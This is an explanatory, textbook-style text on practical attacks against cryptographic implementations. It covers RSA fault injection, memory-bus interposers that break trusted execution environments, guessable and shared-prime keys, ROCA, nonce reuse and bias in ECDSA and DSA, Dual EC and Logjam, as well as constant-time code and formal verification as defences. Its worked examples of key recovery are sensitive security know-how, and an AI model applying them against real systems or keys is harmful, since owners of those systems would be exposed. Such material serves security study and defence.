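An attacker can also make a device miscalculate, for instance by briefly disturbing its power supply or clock. With RSA, one such error can reveal the private key. Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published this attack in 1997. Their first version used a correct and a faulty signature on the same message, but Arjen Lenstra pointed out that the faulty one is enough.

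The attack depends on the device using a shortcut, which is to compute separately modulo each of the two secret primes. In a small example, N = 55, the product of 5 and 11, with public exponent e = 3 and private exponent d = 27. The device signs the message m = 2 as follows.

1. Modulo 5, it computes 2^27, which leaves remainder 3.
2. Modulo 11, it computes 2^27, which leaves remainder 7.
3. It finds the one number below 55 that leaves both remainders. This is the signature, s = 18.

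Anyone can check it, because 18^3 = 5,832 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 55.

Now suppose a fault in step 2 changes the 7 to an 8. The device combines 3 and 8 and outputs s' = 8. This number is still correct modulo 5, so s'^e − m is a multiple of 5. It is wrong modulo 11, so s'^e − m is not a multiple of 11. The attacker computes 8^3 = 512, which leaves remainder 17 modulo 55, and subtracts the message: 17 − 2 = 15. The greatest common divisor of 15 and 55 is 5. In general,

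gcd(s'^e − m, N)

is the prime whose half of the calculation was correct. Finding a greatest common divisor is fast even for numbers with thousands of digits, so a larger N gives almost no protection.

The attacker needs a fault that affects only one of the two halves, but it doesn't matter what the error is or exactly when it happens. He must also know m, so a signature format that mixes in random padding he can't see blocks this simple version of the attack. A device can protect itself by checking each signature with the public exponent before releasing it, which takes little computation because public exponents are usually small.

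Shamir described how an attacker could get the same result without touching the device. Suppose a popular processor multiplies one pair of numbers wrongly because of a design error, as Intel's Pentium did with some divisions in 1994. The attacker builds a message that contains the pair and lies between the two primes. He can do this without knowing the primes, because the square root of n lies between p and q. For n = 77 the square root is about 8.8, so he can send 9. Modulo 7 the 9 becomes 2, but modulo 11 it stays 9. If the processor computes 9 × 9 as 80, only the calculation modulo 11 goes wrong. With the earlier toy key, the device then returns 16 instead of 58. The attacker computes 16^7 − 9, which leaves remainder 49 modulo 77, and 49 shares the factor 7 with 77.

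Shamir's bug was hypothetical. He imagined an agency such as the NSA finding a bug, or asking a manufacturer to plant one, and then breaking the RSA key of any device with the faulty chip by sending it a single message. Testing would probably miss the error, since a 64-bit multiplier has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs.

### Probes on the memory bus

Cloudflare remarked in its rebuttal that someone with physical access to a server could do better than measure its power, and could "just connect the oscilloscope to the memory bus", the wires between processor and memory. In 2025, three attacks of roughly this kind succeeded against *trusted execution environments*.

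A trusted execution environment is a processor feature meant to protect a program and its data even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory and can sign a statement, called an attestation, that a genuine chip is running specific code under this protection. A remote customer checks the attestation before sending any secrets. Intel's versions for servers are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Cloud companies use these features in services they sell under the name "confidential computing".

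All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They work because server processors encrypt memory *deterministically*, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by changing the encryption with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Servers also have to encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory, while the older design handled 512 megabytes.

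Battering RAM's interposer redirects memory accesses so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker reach a protected program's encrypted data through an address he controls. BadRAM, an attack from 2024, had done something similar, and manufacturers had responded with a check when the machine starts. The new interposer behaves normally during the check and changes the addresses later. Researchers at KU Leuven built it with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university put its cost at under 50 euros. The researchers suggested that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could install one, and said that the attack leaves no trace.

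WireTap is a passive attack. According to Intel, the researchers recorded ciphertexts of data that could take only a few values and built a dictionary matching each ciphertext to its plaintext. Both attacks worked on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap group then extended its method to DDR5, the current type, and called the result TEE.fail.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains how this breaks even constant-time code. The attacker wants the secret nonce k of an ECDSA signature, because anyone who has k and the signature can compute the private key. Signing involves computing kG, where G is a public point on the curve. To do this quickly, the program prepares a table of small multiples of G and processes k a few bits at a time. If the table holds 0G, 1G, 2G and 3G, and k is 27, or 01 10 11 in binary, the program uses 1G, then 2G, then 3G. These points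 are public, so the attacker can build a dictionary of the ciphertexts they produce, match each ciphertext that crosses the bus, and recover the digits 1, 2 and 3, which give k. Constant-time code hides which address the program reads, but the ciphertext still reveals which table entry it used.

In this way the researchers observed a single signature on a fully updated machine and extracted the key that signs Intel's attestations. With that key they could sign an attestation for any program on any computer. They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL on AMD's newest server processors, which have a feature that hides ciphertexts from other software but not from a probe on the bus.

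Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker needs to open the machine and control its operating system, which he uses to place the data he wants in the memory module he is watching. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

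Nvidia also offers confidential computing on the graphics processors that run AI models, with attestations of their own. Chuang and colleagues forged the attestation from the Intel processor and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer, so they did not have to break the protection inside Nvidia's chips. The checks passed even though the researchers were running a front end for a language model with no protection. A customer who relies on such checks to hide prompts or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the company running the machine could therefore send them to a machine that exposes them.

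Intel (2025) said it had not promised that its technology would prevent physical attacks of this type. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Both manufacturers had stated this limit in advance, and the attacks change little for customers who trust the data centre and fear only other customers or remote hackers. But many services use these environments so that nobody has to trust the operator. One is the Secret network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts private and had a market value of $57 million. All its validating computers share one master key, which Chuang and colleagues obtained by attacking a single machine.

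Intel has said that it can't change the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so they will remain vulnerable. Some services now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only specific listed processors. Both measures help, but they require trusting whoever guards the building.

Physically guarding a server doesn't stop an attack that works through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor released in 2021. The researchers used a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on its security processor. A second flaw, in the controller for the chip's permanent storage, then let them read the secret seed for the key that signs the chip's attestations.

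## Keys and nonces that can be guessed

Some programs generate keys from so little random data that an attacker can guess them. He then needs only the public key and can do all the work on his own computer, without timing a server or probing its memory.

### Fifteen bits in a 2,048-bit key

A program can't produce randomness by calculation alone. The operating system collects data that an outsider can't predict, such as the exact times of keystrokes and disk accesses, and condenses it into a starting value called a seed. A generator then computes as many random-looking digits from the seed as programs need. The calculation is fixed, so the same seed always produces the same digits and therefore the same key.

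The number of possible keys therefore can't exceed the number of possible seeds. If there are only 2^15 = 32,768 seeds, a program can make at most 32,768 different 2,048-bit RSA keys, so each has at most 15 bits of entropy. The attacker runs the same program with every seed and compares the resulting public keys with the one he wants to break. At one key a second, this takes about nine hours. Generating 4,096-bit keys takes longer, but there are still at most 32,768 to try. Such a key looks normal on its own, because its primes are real primes and nobody could factor their product by ordinary means.

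Debian, a widely used version of Linux, distributed a generator like this for about twenty months. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, blamed a change that Debian had made to its own copy of OpenSSL. A developer had removed code that a debugging tool flagged, which also removed the step that mixed in fresh random data. The output then varied mainly with the process number that Linux gives each running program. According to Debian Wiki, there were 32,767 possible process numbers, and each produced a different stream on each of three processor families, which makes 98,301 streams in all.

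Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. There were so few weak keys that people could generate all those of the common types in advance. Debian distributed blacklists of these keys, and its updated software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, refused them.

Some of the keys are still in use. *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* (Lenski, 2025) found them on 12 SSH servers and 14 TLS servers, and in five users' accounts on code-hosting sites. Two of the SSH servers had a pair of weak keys made with consecutive process numbers. For *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025), Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues uploaded a weak Debian RSA key to GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad, where programmers store code and log in with SSH keys. All three accepted it in January 2025, more than sixteen years after the announcement.

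### A prime in two keys

An attacker who can't guess how a key was made may still find one of its primes in somebody else's key. For example, factoring either of the public numbers 10403 and 10807 alone would require a search, but finding their greatest common divisor, the shared prime 101, takes four steps.

1. 10807 − 10403 = 404.
2. Dividing 10403 by 404 leaves 303.
3. Dividing 404 by 303 leaves 101.
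4. Dividing 303 by 101 leaves nothing, so 101 divides both numbers.

The attacker now knows that 10403 = 101 × 103 and 10807 = 101 × 107, so he can compute both private keys. He used Euclid's algorithm, which takes microseconds on 1,024-bit numbers. The attack should never work on real keys, because there are so many primes of the right size that two people choosing at random would not pick the same one.

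Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, checked whether this was true in practice. Between October 2011 and April 2012, they tried to contact every public address in IPv4, the Internet's older numbering system, and collected the keys of 12.8 million TLS servers and 10.2 million SSH servers. Together with an earlier collection, these keys contained 11.2 million different RSA numbers. Comparing every pair of numbers, at 15 microseconds per pair, would have taken 30 years.

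They used a faster method, *batch gcd*, which Daniel Bernstein had devised. Here it is with three keys, 77, 91 and 323.

1. Multiply all the keys: 77 × 91 × 323 = 2,263,261.
2. To test 77, divide this product by 77² = 5,929 and keep the remainder, 4,312.
3. Divide the remainder by 77 to get 56. This is what the product of the other keys, 91 × 323, leaves when divided by 77.
4. Find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 77. It is 7, so 77 shares the prime 7 with another key.

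The same steps for 323 give 224, which has no factor in common with 323, so that key is safe from this attack. To save work, the program multiplies the keys in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. It then goes back down through the same intermediate products to find the remainders. With this method, the work grows only slightly faster than the number of keys. The calculation took 1.3 hours on rented computers and cost about $5.

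The shared primes exposed 16,717 public keys. The table gives the number of servers affected, along with the results of two other tests.

| Servers with | TLS | SSH |
|---|---|---|
| An RSA key that batch gcd factored | 64,081 (0.50%) | 2,459 (0.03%) |
| A DSA key exposed by a repeated nonce | not tested | 105,728 (1.03%) |
| A weak Debian key | 4,147 (0.03%) | 53,141 (0.52%) |

Another 5.23% of the TLS servers used a key that the manufacturer had put in every device of the same model. Anyone who extracted it from one device had the key to all the others.

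Most of the vulnerable machines were routers, firewalls, cards for managing servers remotely and similar devices rather than ordinary websites. Only two of the factored TLS certificates came from an authority that browsers trust, and both had expired. An attacker with a firewall's key could impersonate the firewall and capture its administrator's password, which may be more useful than reading the traffic to a single website.

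A second group, led by Arjen Lenstra, independently reported the same weakness in 2012. The group found 12,720 such keys, according to the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, quoted in Slashdot's *99.8% Security For Real-World Public Keys* (2012).

### Keys made at first boot

A desktop computer soon collects unpredictable data because somebody is using it. A router has no keyboard, often has no disk, and may not have a working clock. It also tends to make its keys within seconds of first being plugged in.

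At the time, Linux supplied random numbers in two ways. One made programs wait until enough unpredictable data had arrived, while the other, urandom, always answered immediately. All the software that Heninger and colleagues examined used urandom. Linux held back new data from urandom until it estimated that it had collected 192 bits of entropy. On their test machine this took 66 seconds, and the SSH server had started well before then.

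To imitate a simple device, the researchers disabled the sources of randomness it might lack and started the machine 1,000 times. Urandom produced the same stream of digits each time. The only difference between starts was how much of the stream other programs had read before the SSH server did. In 1,000 starts the server received just 27 different values, and it got the most common one 23.7% of the time. The test was deliberately harsh, and the researchers thought most ordinary Linux servers were safe.

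A lack of randomness explains why two devices might generate the same key, but not why they would share only one prime. The researchers traced this to the clock. OpenSSL mixed in the current time, in whole seconds, whenever it drew random digits, and it drew them many times while looking for each prime. Two routers that start with the same seed in the same second can therefore generate the same first prime, then different second primes if one router's clock moves to the next second before the other's.

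- If both finish before the clock reaches the next second, they get the same two primes and so the same key.
- If the clock changes while they are looking for p, they usually get different values of both p and q.
- If it changes while they are looking for q, they have the same p but can get different values of q.

The researchers confirmed this by generating 14 million keys with a simulated clock. Adding the time should have made the keys less predictable, but in the third case it made them easier to break, because any stranger can factor the keys of two routers that share just one prime. If two routers have identical keys, the owner of one can impersonate the other, but a stranger who sees only the public keys learns nothing about their factors.

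Some of the weak keys had a cause other than the clock. One line of IBM management cards used only nine primes, which can form 36 different pairs. All 576 of these cards that the researchers found had a key made from one of those pairs.

### What later scans found

Linux's developers fixed the problem at startup, and several manufacturers issued warnings. Later counts vary widely.

| Collection | Different RSA keys | Keys sharing a prime |
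|---|---|---|
| Heninger and colleagues, 2012 | 11.2 million | 16,717 |
| Hastings and colleagues, 2016 | 81 million | 313,000 |
| Bitsight, about 2021 | 86 million | 13,652 |
| Lenski, 2024 | 11.5 million | none, except Debian keys |

In *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, Hastings, Fried and Heninger examined how manufacturers and owners had responded to the warnings. According to *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*, which summarises their results, companies including Huawei, D-Link and ADTRAN had released significant numbers of new vulnerable devices since 2012.

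These totals are hard to compare, because a larger collection offers more chances of a match and each group collected its keys differently. The security company Bitsight made a fairer comparison by drawing a random sample of 10 million keys from each year. The number of keys sharing a prime fell from over 20,000 in the 2015 sample to just over 1,200 in the 2021 sample. Most of the vulnerable devices still online were types that earlier studies had reported, so the main remaining problem seems to be old, unmaintained equipment.

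Lenski's encouraging result probably understates how common weak keys are on the Internet. More than half of his keys came from public logs of certificates, most of them for websites, and only about 600,000 came from SSH servers. Routers that had generated their own keys were therefore a small part of the sample. Bäumer and colleagues looked at keys that programmers had uploaded to code-hosting sites and found 56 otherwise sound keys with a shared prime in June 2023 but none in January 2025.

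Internet scans also miss phones, which don't normally accept incoming connections. *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) ran cryptographic tests on about 600 million Android devices in the spring of 2024. The tests found some weak RSA keys, which Google attributed to a flaw it had already fixed.

### Primes with a recognisable form

A generator can have plenty of randomness and still produce weak keys if it forces the primes into a pattern. The best-known example is ROCA, a flaw in chips that the German company Infineon sold for smart cards and other security hardware. CRoCS's *Public disclosure* dates the earliest affected chips to 2012.

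Finding a large prime takes a small chip a long time, because it has to test many candidates and most of them turn out to have small factors. Infineon's software saved time by testing only numbers of the form

p = kM + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes, and k and a are random. No number of this form is divisible by any of the primes in M, so more of the candidates pass.

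In a small version, M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, and the powers of 17 leave only 12 different remainders. An ordinary prime larger than 7 could leave any of 48 remainders. Two primes of the special form are 227 = 210 + 17 and 421 = 2 × 210 + 1.

The pattern is visible in the public key. The product of two powers of 17 is another power of 17, so n = 227 × 421 = 95,567 also leaves one of the 12 remainders, in this case 17. With M = 210, a quarter of ordinary keys would pass this test by chance, but with the much larger M used in practice, almost none do. Anyone can therefore recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds.

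To factor n, the attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder of p when divided by M. He then finds k with Coppersmith's method, which recovers a prime when a large enough part of it is known. Infineon's M allows far too many values of a to try, so the researchers replaced M with a smaller number that divides it. This leaves far fewer remainders to guess, and the correct one still gives enough of p for Coppersmith's method to recover the rest.

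In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec et al. (2017) estimated that the attack would take, in the worst case, less than three months on one processor core for a 1,024-bit key and less than 100 years for a 2,048-bit key. The average time is half the worst case. The work can be divided among many machines, so 1,000 cores would finish even the longest 2,048-bit case in about five weeks. For comparison, the largest ordinary RSA number publicly factored has 829 bits, and Bäumer and colleagues report that factoring it took 2,700 core-years.

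The paper estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. About 750,000 of them were Estonian identity cards, which people used to sign contracts and vote online. Estonia suspended the cards' certificates in November 2017 until their owners had replaced the keys. Elsewhere, Bäumer and colleagues found 93 of the flawed keys on GitLab and Launchpad in June 2023. They warned the sites, but still found 25 in January 2025.

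Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) traced a simpler pattern to CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program. The program stored large numbers in 32-bit pieces, but an error filled only 8 bits of each piece with random data and left most of the others at zero. A 1,024-bit prime still contained about 256 random bits, far too many to guess, so the attack uses the zeros to factor the key.

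Suppose the pieces are pairs of decimal digits and the primes are 103 and 211. With x = 100, the primes are x + 3 and 2x + 11. Their product is 21733, which splits into 2, 17 and 33, the coefficients of 2x² + 17x + 33. Factoring this polynomial gives (x + 3)(2x + 11), and setting x = 100 gives the two primes. Computers can factor polynomials quickly even when they have many terms. The trick fails with ordinary primes because their pieces are large, so the multiplication carries digits from one piece to the next and the pieces of the product no longer match the polynomial's coefficients. Factoring real CompleteFTP keys also requires an adjustment for a bit that the program always set to 1.

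Trail of Bits and Hanno Böck recovered 603 RSA keys made by CompleteFTP, and another 26 with a similar pattern whose source they could not identify. The same error left 160-bit private keys for DSA, an older signature scheme, with only about 40 random bits. The researchers recovered 74 of these keys. CompleteFTP's developers had unknowingly fixed the RSA problem in 2019 by switching to a standard library. But customers who updated the program often kept their old keys, as website owners had after Heartbleed.

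### Using a nonce twice

One bad nonce can expose an excellent private key years after the owner made it. In an ECDSA signature, r depends only on the nonce k, and s = (h + rd)/k, where h is the message's hash and d the private key. If the owner signs two messages with the same k, both signatures have the same r, which anyone can notice. The two equations are

s₁ = (h₁ + rd)/k and s₂ = (h₂ + rd)/k.

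Subtracting one from the other cancels the private key, leaving s₁ − s₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/k, where the attacker knows everything except k.

In a toy example, the arithmetic is modulo 23 and the attacker sees r = 11 in both signatures. The hashes are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 9, and the other halves of the signatures are s₁ = 16 and s₂ = 8.

1. He computes h₁ − h₂ = −6, which is 17 modulo 23, and s₁ − s₂ = 8.
2. So k = 17/8. The inverse of 8 is 3, because 8 × 3 = 24 leaves remainder 1, and 17 × 3 = 51 leaves remainder 5. The nonce was 5.
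3. He rearranges the first equation to get d = (s₁k − h₁)/r = (16 × 5 − 3)/11 = 77/11 = 7.

Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, a games console that ran only software carrying Sony's signature. In December 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow announced that Sony had used the same k for every signature. Two signatures were enough to compute the private key, which let people sign their own programs so the console would accept them.

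DSA uses the same equation for s, which explains the 105,728 SSH servers in the 2012 scan. Heninger and colleagues collected about 9.1 million DSA signatures, usually two from each server, and found 4,365 whose r also appeared in another signature. From these they computed 281 private keys, many of which were used by large numbers of devices. In most cases, the matching signatures came from two devices that had generated the same key at first boot and later generated the same nonce.

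The researchers found two such devices running the SSH program Dropbear and collected 50 more signatures from each. The values of r followed the same sequence on both. If one device had handled more connections, the researchers could make the other catch up by connecting to it until the counts matched. Dropbear had taken its seed from Linux at startup and added no new random data afterwards, so it remained predictable even after Linux had collected plenty.

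Debian told users to replace any DSA key they had used on an affected machine, even if they had made it elsewhere, because one signature with a guessable nonce could have revealed the key.

These findings complicate an argument that Lenstra's group made in 2012, in a paper first titled *Ron was wrong, Whit is right*. Ron Rivest co-invented RSA, and Whitfield Diffie co-invented the key exchange whose mathematics DSA builds on. The group argued that RSA is riskier in practice than DSA because each RSA key needs two secret primes, and two keys that share one prime are both exposed. Heninger and colleagues found DSA more worrying, since bad randomness during signing can expose even a well-made key. Kaminsky thought the choice of algorithm mattered much less than how people manage their keys. The scans partly support him, because both algorithms failed on the same kinds of badly designed devices.

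### Nine missing bits

An attacker can find the key without a repeated nonce by combining many signatures, if he knows that each one's k is slightly smaller than it should be. Jančár and colleagues did this with a smart card, using timing to pick out its short nonces.

Solving the signature equation for the nonce gives k = (r/s)d + h/s, in which the attacker knows r/s and h/s. The first signature in the toy example gives k = 5d + 16 modulo 23. If the attacker also knows that the signer's nonces are always between 1 and 5, only five private keys are possible. If a second signature, with a different nonce, gives k = 3d + 4, he can test each of the five by checking whether it puts that nonce between 1 and 5 too.

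| Possible d | First nonce, 5d + 16 | Second nonce, 3d + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 14 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 | 18 |

Only d = 7 makes both nonces small enough.

With real keys there are far too many candidates to list, so the attacker uses *lattice reduction*. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. The correct private key makes all the nonces small at once, and the attacker builds a lattice from the signatures so that this key corresponds to a point unusually close to the origin. Lattice reduction searches for such points by replacing the long steps that define the grid with shorter ones. It becomes very slow as the number of dimensions grows, which Kyber's security depends on, but a few dozen signatures give a lattice small enough for an ordinary computer to reduce.

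PuTTY, a popular SSH program for Windows, had this weakness until 2024. Its developers had tried to avoid bad random numbers by computing each nonce from the private key and the message with a hash function, SHA-512. Cryptographers recommend this general approach because it gives different messages different nonces even on a machine with no source of randomness. PuTTY's developers wrote their version in 2001 and reused it when they added support for ECDSA in 2014.

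PuTTY generated its nonces from SHA-512, which produces 512 bits. P-521, one of the standard curves, needs 521-bit nonces, so the first nine bits of every PuTTY nonce on that curve were zero. On PuTTY's other curves, the bias was too small to matter.

Each signature therefore leaked nine bits of information, so 58 signatures leaked 58 × 9 = 522 bits, just over the length of the private key. Bäumer and colleagues found that 58 signatures yielded the key more than half the time. With 60 signatures, the attack succeeded in all 1,024 trials. No trial took longer than 67 seconds.

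The attacker had to control a server that the victim logged in to about 60 times, because SSH encrypts login signatures and an eavesdropper can't read them. The attacker could then use the key to log in as the victim on other servers. PuTTY's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-31497, in version 0.81, but keys on that curve that had already been used with older versions remained exposed. The researchers tested 24 SSH programs in all and found no bias in the others.

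### A random number generator with a hidden key

The generators in Debian and CompleteFTP were weak by accident. The weakness in Dual EC, a generator that NIST standardised in 2006 from a design supplied by the NSA, may have been deliberate.

Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s, its current state. It computes the point sQ and outputs most of the bits of that point's x-coordinate. Then it computes sP and uses its x-coordinate as the next state. Someone who sees the output can reconstruct sQ by trying about 2^16 values for the missing bits, but finding s from sQ is the same hard problem that protects elliptic-curve keys.

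However, P is some multiple of Q, say P = eQ. Anyone who knows e can multiply sQ by it:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

This gives the next state, and therefore all of the generator's later output. An outsider who has only P and Q can't find e, but whoever chooses the points can pick e first and compute one point from the other. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. Nobody outside the NSA could tell whether the agency had kept such a number.

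Juniper Networks used Dual EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, with its own choice of Q. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS. Researchers who compared versions of ScreenOS found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with another point in 2012. If the intruder knew the matching e, as seems likely, they could decrypt the firewalls' VPN traffic just by recording it. Juniper had said that ScreenOS ran Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden that output from an eavesdropper. But a programming error made ScreenOS skip this step.

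The intruder bypassed the hard problem without solving it. Unlike an ordinary implementation flaw, this weakness exists even in a perfectly written copy of Dual EC. The hard problem still protected the firewalls against everyone who didn't know e.

### A hard problem at an easy size

The Logjam attack of 2015 targets the original form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which uses powers modulo a prime p instead of points on a curve. One side sends g^a mod p, and the exchange is secure only if nobody else can work out a. The attacker does work it out, but for a much smaller prime than the two sides intended to use.

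Like SSL 2.0, TLS had "export" options, one of which limited p to 512 bits. Modern browsers no longer requested it, but many servers still supported it. An attacker who controlled the network could exploit this as follows.

1. The browser asks for ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The attacker changes the request to the export version.
2. The server sends a 512-bit prime and its key share, with a signature. The signature doesn't cover which version the server is using.
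3. The attacker passes this on as a reply to the original request. The signature is valid, and the browser accepts the short prime.
4. The attacker finds the server's secret exponent and computes the session keys. He can then forge the final messages, which would otherwise reveal that he had altered the request.

The attacker has to finish step 4 while the browser is waiting, but most of the work depends only on the prime, so he can do it in advance. The researchers spent a week on computations for one 512-bit prime, after which they could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Since 82% of the vulnerable servers used that prime, they could attack about 7% of the million most popular HTTPS sites. They estimated that a government could afford the preparation for a 1,024-bit prime too. Many servers used keys of that size by choice, so breaking them would have been ordinary cryptanalysis.

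Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. TLS 1.3 also prevents the attack, because changing the request would invalidate the server's signature.

512-bit RSA keys have not disappeared either. Lenski found about 500 such keys and estimated that anyone could factor one on rented computers for less than $100. He mentions a researcher who spent $70 to factor a British energy company's 512-bit key and gained administrator access to its systems.

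## How well the defences work

Most of the flaws described so far were in libraries, the shared programs that carry out cryptography for other software. Mistakes are more common in the applications that use these libraries. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 269 flaws labelled as cryptographic in the CVE database, a public list of known vulnerabilities, between January 2011 and May 2014. Of these, 46 (17%) were in cryptographic libraries and the other 223 were in applications.

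| Mistake in the application | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Sending, storing or logging data unencrypted | 79 |
| Not checking a server's certificate properly | 42 |
| Using a weak or obsolete cipher | 35 |
| Writing a secret key into the program | 25 |
| Other errors in authentication | 22 |
| Starting a random number generator from a predictable value | 16 |
| Other | 4 |

A perfect library would have prevented few of these. Side channels, including padding oracles, made up only 15 of the 269, all of them in libraries. But a flaw in a library can affect every application that uses it, while most of the mistakes in the table affected one program each.

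Misuse was still common years later. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) started with 936 open-source Java applications and found that 88% of those they analysed used cryptographic libraries insecurely. However, a manual check suggested that some of the warnings were false alarms in practice.

One remedy is a library that leaves programmers fewer choices. Lazar and colleagues describe Keyczar, which has one command to encrypt and one to decrypt. It picks the cipher, adds authentication and keeps the keys out of the program's code. This addresses several of the problems in the table, but a programmer can still forget to encrypt at all.

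### What the counts leave out

Lazar and colleagues' count omits Heartbleed because the database classed it as a memory error. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) covers all 312 flaws, of every kind, that the database listed for eight libraries from 2010 to 2020. Of the flaws with a recorded type, 37.2% were memory-safety errors and 27.2% were cryptographic. Cryptographic flaws made up between 4% and 11% of the most severe flaws, depending on the scoring system. An updated study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), found that memory-safety problems had caused or worsened 48.4% of the flaws in libraries written in C and C++. Across all the libraries, errors in cryptographic design and implementation made up 27.5% of flaws, and side channels another 19.4%.

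These figures count only reported flaws, and that number can differ greatly from the number that exist. After Heartbleed, two groups of developers made reduced copies of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL and BoringSSL. Of 59 flaws later found in OpenSSL, 44 also affected LibreSSL and 35 affected BoringSSL. Yet the database listed only six flaws for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL, so a short list may mean only that a project seldom files reports.

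Nobody can count the undiscovered flaws, but how long the known ones lasted gives some idea of how many remain. In the three libraries with usable records, the median time from a flaw's release to its fix was 4.18 years. A library with no known flaws today therefore probably contains some that researchers will report in a few years. We also can't tell from the database which flaws attackers have found and kept secret.

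Deleting code helps. BoringSSL's developers removed 70% of OpenSSL's code, much of it for outdated ciphers and protocols, and so avoided 41% of the later flaws. LibreSSL's developers removed 22% and avoided 25%.

### Constant-time code

Constant-time code is the main defence against timing and cache attacks. Suppose a server computes a 16-byte authentication tag for a message and compares it with the tag that arrived. The obvious program is:

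```
for each position i:
    if tag[i] ≠ received[i], answer "different" and stop
answer "same"
```

An attacker who wants to forge a message sends it with a made-up tag. The program checks the tag one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte, so it runs longer when the first byte is right. The attacker tries up to 256 values for that byte, keeps the one that takes longest to check, and moves on to the next byte. A 16-byte tag takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the timing noise, instead of up to 2^128.

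The constant-time version always goes through all 16 bytes:

```
d = 0
for each position i:
    d = d OR (tag[i] XOR received[i])
answer "same" if d = 0, otherwise "different"
```

The program XORs each byte of the attacker's tag with the corresponding byte of the correct tag, which gives 0 when the two match. It then ORs the result into d, which keeps every 1 bit that has appeared so far. If the correct tag begins 83, 18, 65 and the attacker sent 83, 20, 65, the XORs are 0, 6 and 0. From the second byte on, d can't return to 0, but the program still checks every remaining byte, so it reveals only whether the whole tag was right, which the server's reply reveals anyway.

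A compiler can undo this work. It has to preserve a program's output but not its running time, so if it detects that d never returns to 0, it may add an early exit. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a cryptographer who has led work on verified libraries, describes compilers turning constant-time code into branching code as a systematic problem. Even if the compiler keeps the code constant-time, the processor may not behave as the programmer assumed, as Spectre, Hertzbleed and GoFetch showed.

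To prove that code doesn't leak, a programmer first needs a *leakage model*, a formal statement of what the attacker can observe. In the usual model for constant-time code, the attacker sees every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses. The code is safe in this model if changing the secret never changes what the attacker sees, apart from the final answer. The first program fails this test because, when the attacker sends 83, 20, 65, it stops at the second byte if the tag begins 83, 18 and at the first if the tag begins 84, 18. The second program passes. GoFetch worked against code that passes because Apple's prefetcher exposed the contents of memory, which the model doesn't cover.

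Some tools check programs for timing leaks, either by following secrets through the code or by measuring its running time. In 2022 Ján Jančár and other researchers surveyed 44 developers of 27 open-source cryptographic libraries to find out why few of them used these tools. The developers knew that timing attacks could be serious, but they often put other work first because protecting the code seemed to take a huge amount of time. That is reasonable for a volunteer with a list of known bugs, but it means that leaks like KyberSlash stay in the code until someone else finds them.

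### Proofs about programs

*Formal verification* replaces testing with a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. This helps most with rare errors. Cryptographic programs split large numbers into pieces, and when the sum of two pieces is too large to fit in one, the program must carry the excess into the next. A program that omits a carry in one unusual case still passes almost every test. A proof covers every input, so the programmer can't complete it without handling that case.

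HACL* is one of the largest verified libraries. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University wrote it in F*, a language for writing programs and proving properties of them. They proved that the code is memory-safe and matches a mathematical description of each algorithm. HACL* also gives secrets a special type, and F* rejects code that branches on a secret or uses one as an address. A tool called KaRaMeL then translates the code into C. EverCrypt combines HACL* with verified assembly code and picks the fastest version for each processor. Fiat-Crypto generates code for arithmetic modulo a given prime, together with a proof. Google uses some of this code in BoringSSL, and so in Chrome. The proofs cover the arithmetic but not the protocol that uses it.

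Bhargavan, who led the work on HACL*, gives an unusually detailed account of its record. Firefox and Linux both use code from the library. Researchers and doctoral students spent many years writing 245,000 lines of F* to produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Over nine years of use, developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. They found errors more often in about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different machines. Those lines are little more than 1% of the total, which suggests that the proofs worked for the code they covered.

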